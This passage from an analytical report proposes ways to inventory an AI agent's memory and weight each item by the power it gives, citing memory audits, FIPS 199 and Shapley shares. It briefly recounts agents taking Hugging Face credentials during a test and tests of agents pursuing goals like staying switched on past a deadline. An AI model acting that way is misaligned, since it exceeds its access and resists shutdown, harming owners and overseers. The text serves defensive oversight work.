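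*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on real documents. The researchers trained classifiers on 16,000 US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, using the officials' own classifications as the correct answers. A simple word-weighting classifier scored 99.0% on the raw cables, but many of them still contained marks such as "(S)" for secret at the start of a paragraph. When the researchers removed these marks, the score fell to 86.3%. BERT, a language model, scored highest on the cleaned cables, at 89.1%, and found 87% of the sensitive ones.

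Such a score would be much less useful on an agent's memory, where strategic items are rare. BERT's figures imply that it flagged about 8% of the non-sensitive cables. Suppose an agent has 10,000 notes, 50 of them strategic, and the same error rates apply. BERT would find about 43 of the 50, but it would also flag about 800 harmless notes, so only about one alert in twenty would be real. Reviewing the roughly 850 flagged notes would still take a person far less time than reviewing all 10,000, but the classifier's raw count of strategic items would be far too high.

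Training on a company's own documents might help. De Bourcy and colleagues retrained the Privacy Filter on a tenth of a set of legal and medical questions, and its F1 score on that set rose from 55% to 96%. Those examples were labelled for personal data, though, and few companies have a large collection of labelled bid notes to train on.

### What audits of agent memory count

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the long-term memory of five commercial products (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika). They invented two people with 83 attributes each, in 11 categories such as health, finances and family, and chose rare values that a product could not guess. Software then posed as these people and asked the products for help with everyday tasks, mentioning personal details in the process but never asking the products to remember anything.

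The researchers deleted the chat histories and checked what remained. An attribute counted as stored if it appeared on the product's memory page or if the product stated it correctly when asked. ChatGPT had stored 67 of the 83 attributes and Claude 26, the fewest. Asking about one attribute at a time revealed more than the memory pages did, by an average of 21 percentage points. Gemini and Copilot showed nothing on their memory pages in this test, although each had stored about a third or more of the attributes. A deployer that copied its inventory from such a page would undercount the stored attributes.

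After the researchers deleted both the histories and the stored memories and waited 48 hours, ChatGPT still gave the right value in 26.7% of answers to direct questions. The audit covered only two invented people, and it used only free accounts, so products sold to businesses may behave differently.

None of the 83 attributes is a business secret. The list, which draws on California's privacy law, includes a person's employer and job title but nothing about the employer's plans. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a tool that organisations can use to check agent software for exposed credentials, risky settings and excessive privileges, such as overly broad access to files. No comparable audit appears to have measured how many trade secrets, plans or design weaknesses agents keep in memory.

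The closest evidence comes from *AgentTell* (2026), which tested agents that use web browsers. The secrets it tested were mostly facts about the user or the user's organisation, such as a job or a level of access. Agents wrote the secret into memory in 93.3% of sessions when the task required the secret, and in 25.5% when it did not. Secrets written into memory leaked more than 80% of the time in both cases. If the same is true of business secrets, an agent's memory will contain some that its work never required.

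Jarin's method would work for business secrets with few changes. The pump maker could plant an invented tender price and an invented flaw in a copy of its shared drive, let the agent do a week of ordinary supplier work, and then search the agent's stores and question it. Because the company had invented both items, it would know what to look for.

### Information the agent worked out for itself

Agents create some of the information they hold. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that helps a research group with crystallography and writes each user's preferred methods into a shared "playbook". These entries may reveal what the group is working on before it publishes anything. The agent records whatever improves its work and has no way to mark what is sensitive.

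A workable rule is to count a conclusion once it exists as text the agent can reread, and to classify it by its content. Suppose the pump maker's agent notices large orders of a special alloy and writes, "New pump probably launches in March." Under this rule, the note counts as an operational plan with the orders as its source, even though nobody told the agent the date. The agent may be wrong, so the entry should mark the date as an inference.

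The rule works less well on the playbook. Each line is only a temperature or a setting, and only someone who reads the lines together can see the research direction. The inventory would list the lines but not the research direction they reveal. Counting everything an agent could possibly infer would be worse, however, because that list would be endless.

### Information the agent can fetch

An agent connected to the contract database can read any contract in a second without needing to keep a copy. The definition of holdings already includes such material, so an inventory should count all non-public information the agent's current permissions let it read, in a separate column from what it has stored.

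The two columns matter when the company withdraws access. If it disconnects the shared drive, the bid prices leave the "can fetch" column at once, but a copy in the memory file stays in the "stored" column until somebody deletes it. Separate columns also save work, because the company can search the drive once and use the result for every agent with access.

In the Medicare incident, the rule would have listed none of the portal's program files, even after the flaw exposed them, because OpenAI's agent never had permission to read them. The inventory therefore needs an entry for the flaw that names the server it exposes. A list based only on permissions omits anything else an agent can read with a working exploit or a stray key.

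### Information in a model's parameters

A language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can retain facts from the training data. They contain no readable text, so no scanner can search them for a bid price, and the only way to check for one is to prompt the model.

For this case an inventory could use two grades. An item is "possible" if it was in non-public data used to train the model, and "confirmed" if the model produces it with nothing relevant in its context. Suppose the pump maker trains a model on its old tender files. Every price in them is then "possible". The company asks the model for ten past bids, each between €900,000 and €1.1 million. Guessing to the nearest thousand would be right about once in 200 tries, so the chance of getting three or more of the ten right by luck is about 1 in 70,000. The company should also put the same questions to the version of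 the model from before this training, in case some of the prices had been published.

A model that fails to answer may still hold the item. In Jarin's audit, Replika disclosed none of the health attributes when asked directly but all of them when asked to do a task that needed them. A failed test should therefore leave an item at "possible". It should stay there as long as the model is in use, since removing a fact from a trained model may require retraining it.

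A company that rents a model from a developer usually cannot apply the first grade, because it does not know the training data. It can only test whether the model holds the company's own secrets and record the rest as unknown. Flaws that the agent has found and written down belong in the inventory under the rule for conclusions, but the model's skill at finding new ones does not, because a skill is not an item of information.

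### Context, labels and records of origin

A critic could object that searching text for strategic information is a mistake, because sensitivity depends on context. "We go in at 985" could refer to a tender, a train or a delivery slot. Even if it is a bid, it loses nearly all its strategic value once the deadline passes. No classifier can tell from the sentence alone what it refers to or whether the deadline has passed.

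The objection is largely right, and the tests support it. De Bourcy and colleagues wrote conversations that defined a code word for an account number early on and gave the number much later. The Privacy Filter missed more of the numbers as the distance grew. The problem is often worse in a memory file, since the explanation may be in an e-mail that the agent read last month and never copied.

The people who write a document usually know its context. The pump maker's sales director knows that the tender sheet is confidential and when the deadline falls, so she can label it "confidential until Friday noon". Reading an existing label is much easier than guessing a missing one. The simple classifier that scored 99.0% on the raw diplomatic cables relied mostly on the officials' own marks. Labels depend on the judgment of whoever chose them, and the classifier's score doesn't show that the officials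 had judged the cables correctly.

For a label to help with an agent's notes, it has to follow the information into them. This requires a record of origin, which lists the sources the agent used for each note. Write ℓ for the level of a label, from 0 for public upwards. A cautious rule then gives a new note n the highest level among its sources:

ℓ(n) = max { ℓ(s) : s is a source of n }.

If the agent writes "we go in at 985" after reading the tender sheet, the note inherits the sheet's label and expiry date. This rule does not depend on the note's wording, so unlike fingerprinting, it still works when the agent paraphrases the sheet.

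The rule tends to label too much. An agent that has the tender sheet in its context all day may also note that a supplier prefers calls before noon, and software may record the sheet as a source of that note too. Within weeks, most of the memory could be labelled confidential. A person or a classifier could lower such labels afterwards, and any mistakes then would at least involve notes the company knows about. The rule can also label too little. The alloy orders might each be marked "internal", but the launch date the agent inferred from them deserves a higher level.

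Engineers have begun to build such records. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) proposes tracking how each result in a shared agent memory was derived, so that the system can automatically check whether any result breaks the limits on who may read a given database column. This works best for database queries, where the software can identify exactly which columns were used. For free text, it may be able to identify only which documents were in the context.

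Records of origin are more useful than labels for information from outside the company. Nobody at OpenAI had labelled Hugging Face's keys, but a record that a string came from another company's server during a test would have been reason enough to inspect it. A deployer can keep such records even when it does not know what an item means.

The records are also sensitive. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, who noted that the logs needed to trace an agent's errors can become a form of surveillance. The suggestions included layered logs and access based on the reader's role. A record of origin can also omit the text it describes. The source file's number, the time and the label are enough to show that the note about 985 came from the tender sheet, and a thief who stole only that record would not learn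 the price.

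## How could one item be weighted by the power it gives?

A search of the agent's memory file might turn up a refund card, a backup key, a bid price and a flaw in the supplier portal. A plain list counts these items equally, so the company also needs weights to show which matter most. A power weight reflects how much an item increases what its holder can achieve. Most official scales for sensitive information produce harm weights instead, which reflect the damage that disclosure would do to the owner or to the person described.

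### Impact levels in FIPS 199

US federal agencies rate their unclassified information as low, moderate or high impact under FIPS 199. That standard, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), defines the levels by how badly a security failure would affect the organisation's operations, its assets or individuals. A limited effect is rated low, a serious one moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one high. For example, minor financial loss is rated low, while major financial loss or loss of life is rated high.

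An agency gives each type of information three ratings. They cover loss of confidentiality (the wrong person reads it), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) and availability (people who need it can't get it). For each of the three, a computer system takes the highest rating among the types of information it holds:

level(system) = max { level(t) : t is a type of information on the system }.

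In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings that need no secrecy and routine administrative records rated low for confidentiality. The rule gives the whole system a low confidentiality rating. The plant's managers raise it to moderate because disclosing how the system works could do more damage than disclosing either type of information.

The confidentiality rating is the relevant one for an agent that only reads, and it weights an item by harm. If the pump maker used the scale, its casting records might rate high because a competitor who got them could cause it a major financial loss, even though an agent can do little with them. The guards' rota would probably rate low.

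A footnote in FIPS 199 comes closer to measuring power. It requires agencies to protect routing tables, password files and encryption-key information at the level of the most sensitive user information on the same system, so a password's rating depends on what it opens. But the footnote would not raise that rating if the same password also opened another, more important system.

Harm and power weights will agree on many items. The damage from disclosing a flaw, for example, includes whatever an attacker does with it, so a careful assessor would often rate the flaw high on harm too. The weights disagree when disclosure hurts someone without enabling much, which is common with the GDPR's special categories, and when the damage falls on somebody else, as with the Hugging Face keys that OpenAI's agents took.

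### Labels in agent-security research

Researchers who study agent security have mostly borrowed the same idea. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of that research, propose that a system should allow an agent's action only if trust in the agent exceeds the risk of the action by a set margin. They calculate the risk as

R = max(r_conf, r_rev, r_scope),

where r_conf is the sensitivity of the data, r_rev is how hard the action is to undo, and r_scope is how far its effects could spread. The first term comes from labels such as "public", "internal" and "restricted". Shi and colleagues say that the risk measure deliberately covers impact and leaves out likelihood.

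Labels of this kind are also harm weights, because an owner restricts a document when disclosing it would be harmful. Shi and colleagues also link r_conf to the number of bits an action could leak, but that number is a poor measure of the power the information gives. Whether the pump maker's network monitoring will be off on Saturday is a single bit, and it would be useful to an intruder. The larger test file that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face was 731 MB and could hold nearly six billion bits.

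The r_scope term comes closer to measuring power, since one way to calculate it is to count every resource that a user can reach through a chain of permissions. But it applies to an action that the agent is about to take, and an inventory needs a rating for a key that an agent has held for a month without using.

### High value assets

The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for federal agencies, has addressed information's value to an opponent more directly. Its *Management of Federal High Value Assets* (2016) required agencies to list their most important systems and data, starting from FIPS 199 and then considering each asset's value to a potential adversary. The criteria also included the interest that criminals had shown and the quantity and uniqueness of the information. There was no minimum FIPS 199 rating, so a system could make the list without a high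 one.

OMB's *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies* (2018) replaced that memorandum and kept value to adversaries as a criterion. An agency can now designate information as a high value asset if it is "of high value to the Government or its adversaries", if an essential mission depends on it, or if the security of the federal civilian agencies as a whole depends on it.

Like an OPSEC list, a list based on this question could include the guards' rota. But OMB's guidance doesn't weight items by the power they give. An asset either has the designation or doesn't, and any ranking among designated assets is by priority for protection. The usual entry is also a whole system, far larger than a line in a memory file. And the adversary in the guidance is a foreign state or a criminal group, whose aims may differ from those of an agent that has gone wrong inside the company.

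### From the value of information to a power weight

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked out how much a decision-maker should pay to learn a single fact before choosing. The answer is the expected result with the fact minus the expected result without it.

Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, the company should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 9/32. Learning the rival bid would double that profit, while learning its own cost would add only 1/96. The rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much to the company, which might well have regarded its own cost as the more sensitive figure.

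Howard's value applies to one decision-maker with one aim. Power concerns many aims, so a power weight has to average over a list of goals that the assessor states beforehand. Write S for an agent's holdings, and p(g) for the share that goal g has in the average, with all the shares adding up to 1. Then

V(S) = Σ over goals g of p(g) × max over plans π of P(success at g | π, S),

and the weight of item i on its own is

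w(i) = V({i}) − V(∅).

The symbol ∅ means the agent has no listed items. It still has its tools, its model's general knowledge, and anything it can look up.

The maximum over plans should be calculated by averaging over the passwords that the company might have chosen. A calculation that used only the actual password, "kestrel", would give it a weight of zero, because the plan "type kestrel" would open the portal even for an agent that had never seen the password. A tester could build many copies of the portal with different random passwords and look for the one plan that does best across all of them. "Type kestrel" would fail in nearly every copy, while "type the password in the notes" would work in all of them. Calculated this way, no weight can be negative, because an agent can always ignore an item.

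### Gain functions and formal power

Quantitative information flow, the field that measures how much a program reveals about a secret, has a closely related formula. For years the field measured leaks mainly in bits or by the chance of guessing the whole secret in one try. In *Measuring Information Leakage Using Generalized Gain Functions* (2012), Mário Alvim and colleagues replaced these measures with a gain function g(w, x), the amount an adversary gains from guess w when the secret is x. The function can assign value to a guess that is nearly right, a guess at part of the secret, or success within three tries.

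The adversary's prospects before the leak are then

max over w of Σ over x of P(x) × g(w, x),

and after the leak the adversary can choose a different w for each thing it might have seen. With a single goal, V is the same quantity, with plans in place of guesses. Alvim and colleagues compared before and after by a ratio, whereas the power weight is a difference. Both put single items in the same order, because every item has the same baseline. A difference is easier to use when the baseline is close to zero.

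The averaging over goals resembles the definition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They consider an agent in a situation s that could have any of many reward functions R, each scoring situations differently. The agent's power in s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E over R of [ V*(s, R) − R(s) ].

V*(s, R) is the best total reward the agent can get from s onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, and the factor in front rescales the result.

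Turner's agent always knows what situation it is in and how its world works, so telling it a fact can't increase its power. A credential still could, if "holding the key" is part of the situation. The power weight keeps Turner's average over goals but assumes an agent that lacks some of this knowledge, so information can be useful to it.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester gives an agent a list of goals, such as moving money, copying a protected file and staying switched on past a deadline. The tester tries each goal with different holdings in a copy of a company's systems. All the figures here are invented:

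| Holdings | V, average success | Power weight | Count of personal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | n/a | 0 |
| 50,000 customer records | 0.08 | 0.03 | 50,000 |
| A network diagram | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 |
| An unpatched flaw | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |

Counting personal records scores both the diagram and the flaw as zero, although knowing the flaw triples the agent's success rate. Weighting by power doesn't automatically favour strategic information, since the customer records matter more than the diagram in this example. It could also show that a particular diagram was hardly worth listing.

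Each weight compares one item with nothing. The agent's success with all three items together may differ from what the separate weights suggest.

### Exclusivity

The baseline, V(∅), already accounts for information that anyone can get. It includes whatever a published flaw makes possible, so a copy in the agent's notes adds only the few minutes it saves. The 14 public user credentials in the Hugging Face incident would keep more of their weight because they were harder to find.

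An item can also be worth less when others hold it. If two rivals with the same costs both know the pump maker's bid price, and each knows that the other does, each has a reason to undercut the other. The winning bid then falls towards €850,000, which removes the extra profit that a single rival would make from knowing the price. A database key, however, works just as well for a second holder, at least until the additional activity alerts the owner.

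A fixed discount for shared information would therefore be wrong for many items. It is better to include the other holders in the test, so that V measures how often the agent succeeds when they also use the item.

### Ageing

The weight of a flaw also falls over time. If the owner has a constant chance r of patching it each month, and the patch removes the whole advantage, the expected weight after t months is

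w(t) = w(0) × (1 − r)ᵗ.

If r is 10%, the flaw in the example has an expected weight of 0.10 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.053, after six months. Its actual weight by then is either 0.10, if the flaw still works, or zero, if it is gone. The pump maker can check its own portal and record which is true. The expected figure is more useful for flaws in other people's systems, where checking might itself be an intrusion.

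Bid prices and temporary credentials expire at a fixed time, so an inventory could store an expiry date for them and a monthly rate for flaws.

### How long secret flaws used to last

The best-known figures on the life of a software flaw date from 2017, when the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The study used a private collection of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developer does not yet know about, and the exploits written for them. The average time from private discovery to public disclosure was 6.9 years. In a given year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws.

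About a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more, according to The Intercept (2017). If exploits died at a constant monthly rate with the same average lifetime, a quarter would last less than about 24 months and another quarter would last more than about 9.6 years. The simple formula therefore fits these data fairly well, though somewhat more exploits died early than it predicts. RAND also found that neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely used programs died sooner than others, so an inventory could not have used severity or how widely a program was used to set a different rate for each flaw.

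People in the trade disagreed with the long lifetime. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average he had seen was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. The choice matters a great deal for the weight:

| Basis for the rate | Chance of loss each month | Weight of the example flaw after six months |
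|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 0.053 |
| Brown's average of one year | About 8% | About 0.061 |
| RAND's average of 6.9 years | About 1.2% | About 0.093 |

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection was small and may have been unusual. The collection also shows how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy mostly want to know how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Both rates matter for a power weight because publication usually leads to a patch that makes the flaw useless, but a second secret discovery only ends the first holder's exclusivity.

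In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported a much higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock*. They studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and other software, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year. For Android alone, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days. Their data came from flaws reported to developers, which are probably easier to find than those in a private collection. Rediscovery rates also depend on the length of time measured, according to RAND's slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*.

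### Flaws that AI tools find

Those figures date from before AI models could search code for flaws at scale, and events in 2026 suggest that rediscovery is now much faster for some software. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained that AI-generated reports had made the project's private security list almost unmanageable. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers using automated tools were independently finding the same bugs, and that maintainers often had to point them to fixes made weeks earlier. According to new kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers find the same bug this way, "often on the same day". By comparison, RAND had put the chance that an outsider would disclose a flaw within 90 days at less than 1%.

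Torvalds concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", because anyone else with the same tool can find them too. An agent with that tool could find the bug itself, so V(∅) already includes most of what the bug makes possible. A note about the bug saves the agent some searching, and the note's weight should reflect that saving.

This evidence has limits. Torvalds and his colleagues describe duplicates among reported bugs but give no rate. Flaws that today's tools miss may last as long as before, and people who keep a flaw secret don't report it to the list. Anyone can also inspect Linux, whereas the pump maker's supplier portal runs on one company's server and few strangers have a reason to study it. How long the portal's flaw lasts depends mainly on whether someone at the company acts on the tester's report.

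AI also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks. In CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities for feds* (2026), Nick Andersen, acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave this as one reason for a new directive on which flaws federal agencies should patch first. Faster attacks and faster rediscovery both make the weight of a flaw change more quickly. A rate of decay based on 2017 data would probably give many flaws in common software too much weight after six months, but could still be about right for an obscure program.

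### Biosecurity data levels

Biologists have proposed a scale that grades information by what it enables. The proposal concerns the data used to train biological AI models, which can predict how a protein or a virus will behave. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) and assign data to them by how much each kind is likely to contribute to dangerous capabilities:

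| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not named below; no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, in virus families likely to infect humans |
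| BDL-4 | Enhanced forms of such traits, in families likely to cause human pandemics |

Experiments give the scale some support. When developers left viral proteins out of the training data for the model ESM3, it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Another model, Evo 2, was trained without viruses that infect complex organisms, and it did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Some of the paper's authors then trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, and it became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

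These tests measure something very like a power weight. They compare a model's performance with and without a body of data on a short list of stated tasks. The list is short because the tests concern one kind of danger, which avoids much of the difficulty of choosing goals. But the experiments tested only broad bodies of data, mostly at the lowest restricted level. Bloomfield and colleagues present the rest of the ranking as hypotheses. They assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for dangerous capabilities, but acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can generalise well from sequences, the levels will need revision.

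Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Support for the proposal may be weaker than that suggests, because Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers endorsed data controls in general, and offer the five levels as a way to design them. The restrictions would cover only an estimated 1% of biological data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu.

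*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a practical objection in its title. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing does more good than harm during such an outbreak. Someone would still have to decide, in the first uncertain weeks, whether an outbreak was significant. A grade based on capability alone doesn't settle who should have the data, because the people developing a vaccine need the same capability.

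### The choice of goals

An agent's inventory covers many more kinds of danger than a pandemic, and the assessor has to choose the goals. A critic could say that this lets the assessor choose the answer. Suppose half the goals in the example are technical, such as taking control of a server, and half work through people, such as persuading a clerk to make a payment. The invented weights might break down like this:

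| Item | Technical goals | Goals through people | Weight if half are technical | Weight if three-quarters are technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Network diagram | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Unpatched flaw | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The records and the diagram swap ranks once technical goals make up more than 62.5% of the average. The flaw stays first unless technical goals make up less than about 6%. So the critic is right about items with similar scores. A company could adjust the list to favour either the records or the diagram, but it would find it much harder to move the flaw out of first place.

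No formula can remove the choice of goals. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible goal only if the second can be produced from the first, perhaps by adding noise. The full network diagram is at least as useful as a blurred copy for any goal, because the copy can be made from the diagram. Neither the diagram nor the customer records can be produced from the other, so which one ranks higher depends on the agent's goals.

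Harm weights depend on the assessor too, since FIPS 199 leaves each agency to judge which losses are "serious" and which are "severe". With a stated list of goals, outsiders can at least see where the assessor used judgment. An assessor could publish the list, calculate the weights under several mixes of goals, and mark any ranking that changes between mixes as unsettled.

### The difficulty of measuring V

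Measuring the weights is a more serious problem. Suppose the invented figures came from 1,000 independent test runs with each set of holdings. The flaw's weight would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.13. The diagram's interval would run from just below zero to about 0.04, so the tester could not be sure that the diagram helped at all. Reliably telling the diagram's weight from the records' weight would take about 11,000 runs with each. Testing an agent with 10,000 notes this way would cost far more than any company would pay.

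A test can also give too low a weight, because V refers to the best plan available and a test shows only what the tested agent managed. A model trained to refuse hacking tasks might never use the flaw, which would then get a weight of zero, even though an outsider who took over the agent could use it at once. Testers could reduce this error by using a model without such training or by having a human expert choose the plan, but both methods add to the cost. Testers would also have to replicate the company's systems, including the payments clerk and her habits, closely enough for the results to apply to the real company.

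Exact weights are therefore realistic only for a few important items or for research. A laboratory could measure the average weight of an item such as a working database key across many simulated companies and publish it as a reference value. No table of such values exists. A deployer using one would still have to adjust each value for its own systems, since the same kind of key may open a contract archive in one company and the payroll in another.

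### Weights for better agents

Weights also go out of date when the agent improves. A more capable agent might use a network diagram that was nearly useless to its predecessor to find a workable route through the network, so the diagram's weight would rise even though the file hadn't changed. A company that replaced the model behind its agent would therefore need to weigh everything again.

Some weights would fall, however. Suppose a new model succeeds at 30% of the goals when given none of the listed items and 32% when given the flaw, because it can usually find the flaw by itself. The flaw's weight drops from 0.10 to 0.02, even though the agent is now six times as likely as before to succeed without any of the items. Someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly think the risk had fallen.

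A power weight measures how much an item adds to V, the total of what the agent can do. Next to the weights, an inventory should report V(∅), which is V when the agent holds no items, along with the model, the tools and the date of the test. If V(∅) is high, deleting items from the agent's memory will achieve little, and the company would do better to restrict the agent's tools.

### Coarse bands

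When nobody can measure V, a deployer can use a few bands instead. Andersen's plan for patching is similar. He wants agencies to consider whether the flawed system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, and whether they could automate the attack. None of these questions requires a probability, and two of them concern what an attacker can do with the flaw.

A rule for an agent's holdings could use two questions. Can the agent use the item without a person's cooperation or any further item? Does the item help with many of the stated goals? Two "yes" answers would put it in the high band, one in the moderate band, and none in the low band. For the pump maker, the results might look like this, next to harm ratings in the style of FIPS 199:

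| Item | Harm rating | Power band, agent with e-mail only | Power band, agent that can run code on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impeller drawing | High | Low | Low |
| Next year's bid price | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A manager's secret | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Network diagram | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Flaw in the supplier portal | High | Moderate | High |
| Machine key to the contract database | Moderate | Moderate | High |

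The drawing has the largest gap between the two scales. The company should still guard it, but it should not dominate an estimate of what the agent could do. The last two rows change with the agent's tools, and a harm rating would not show that change.

Bands are quick to assign, and two assessors are more likely to agree on a band than on a number. But bands hide large differences, since a key to one contract database and a key to every system in the company would both be in the high band. A small change in weight can also move an item near a boundary into a different band. If the high band began at a weight of 0.05, the example flaw would still be in it after six months, at 0.053, and would drop out a month later, at 0.048, although nothing about the server had changed.

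A deployer could limit both problems by sorting items into bands and closely studying only those in the high band. If that band held about 1% of an agent's notes, the same share of biological data that would be restricted, an agent with 10,000 notes would have about 100 items to examine. An expert could record which account each item opens, which goals it serves and when it stops working.

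## How do weights change when items are combined or copied?

In the invented test, the network diagram alone raised V, the agent's average success over the stated goals, by 0.02, and the unpatched flaw alone raised it by 0.10. If an agent has both, it can use the flaw to take control of the supplier portal and the diagram to see what it can reach from there. V rises from 0.05 with neither item to 0.45 with both, and this gain of 0.40 is more than three times the sum of their separate weights.

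Adding single weights can also rank combinations in the wrong order. Suppose the customer records, which have a weight of 0.03, don't help an agent use the flaw, so V with the records and the flaw is 0.18. The weights add up to 0.13 for that pair and 0.12 for the diagram and the flaw. The records and the flaw therefore look slightly more dangerous, although an agent with the diagram and the flaw succeeds two and a half times as often. Adjusting the weights doesn't fix this, because raising the diagram's weight to 0.30 would correct its total with the flaw but overstate the diagram fifteenfold for an agent that lacks the flaw.

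### The Shapley division

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a joint gain among the members of a team, and it works equally well for items of information. The tester adds the items one at a time, notes how much each raises V when it arrives, and averages the results over every possible order. Two items have only two orders:

| Order | Rise from the diagram | Rise from the flaw |
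|---|---|---|
| Diagram first | 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.45 − 0.07 = 0.38 |
| Flaw first | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The shares, 0.16 and 0.24, add up to the whole gain of 0.40. For n items, the share of item i is

share(i) = (1 / n!) × Σ over orders of [ V(items before i, and i) − V(items before i) ].

Shares are a fair way to report what makes up the total, but a poor guide to the effect of deleting an item. Deleting the diagram would lower V by 0.30, from 0.45 to 0.15, which is nearly twice the diagram's share. Both the share and the reduction also depend on what else the agent holds. Once the company patches the flaw, the diagram is worth 0.02 again.

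The exact calculation needs V for every subset of the items. Two items have 4 subsets, ten have 1,024, and the hundred notes that an agent might have in its high band have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A tester can instead sample random orders of the items. Sampling 5,000 orders of a hundred items, with one test run at each step, takes about half a million runs. Even then, the margin of error on each share is about 0.02 if the agent succeeds roughly half the time.

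A cheaper check looks only at pairs. For items i and j, the tester calculates

V({i, j}) − V({i}) − V({j}) + V(∅).

The result for the diagram and the flaw is 0.28. A pair with a large positive result like this deserves its own entry in the inventory. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, so even this check is practical only for the most important items. It also misses any set of three items that is useful only when all three are combined.

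### Two routes to the same result

Some items add less together than they do separately. An agent that uses the flaw to run commands on the supplier portal can find the machine key to the contract database there. Suppose the key also has a weight of 0.10 by itself, and V with both the key and the flaw is 0.16. Together they add 0.11, less than the 0.20 total of their separate weights, so the pair formula gives −0.09.

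Here each item's Shapley share is 0.055, but deleting either one would lower V by only 0.01, because the agent would still have the other route. A company that checked deletions one at a time might conclude that neither item was worth removing, even though removing both would return V to 0.05.

### Classification by compilation

US secrecy rules have long covered harmless items that can be sensitive together. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the system for classifying national security information, and the implementing rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still cite its sections. Under what is known as classification by compilation, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards and that the items do not reveal individually.

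Suppose the network diagram and the tester's report belonged to a federal dam and neither was classified. The diagram shows that a supplier portal can reach the machines that operate the gates, and the report shows that an outsider can control the portal. Together they reveal that an outsider could open the gates. The order's categories include vulnerabilities of installations relating to national security, so an official could classify the two files as a set.

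The order also requires anyone writing a new document based on classified ones to carry forward the sources' markings, use the longest classification period among them and list the sources. This resembles the rule that gives an agent's note the highest label of any source. The compilation rule covers cases where that label is too low, as it was when the pump maker's agent worked out a launch date from ordinary alloy orders.

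The order has two limits as a model for an inventory. It measures damage to national security, which makes it a harm weight, and it has no corresponding rule for items that together add less than the sum of what each adds alone.

### The mosaic argument

Government lawyers often use a broader version of the same point, known as the mosaic theory, to keep documents from the public. According to Just Security, the US government has increasingly used it since the September 2001 attacks to resist freedom-of-information requests that seem to touch on national security. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes a federal appeals court that cited the Supreme Court in accepting that a fact may look trivial to the uninformed but matter greatly to someone with "a broad view of the scene".

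The main criticism of the mosaic theory is that it can justify withholding anything, since any fact might be a piece of some mosaic. The agency can decline to show the other pieces because they are secret too, and a judge who hasn't seen them has little basis for disagreeing. Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, argued in an interview with Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough for the government to use it to justify withholding material. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, argued that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that the government usually offers it as an argument for a particular result.

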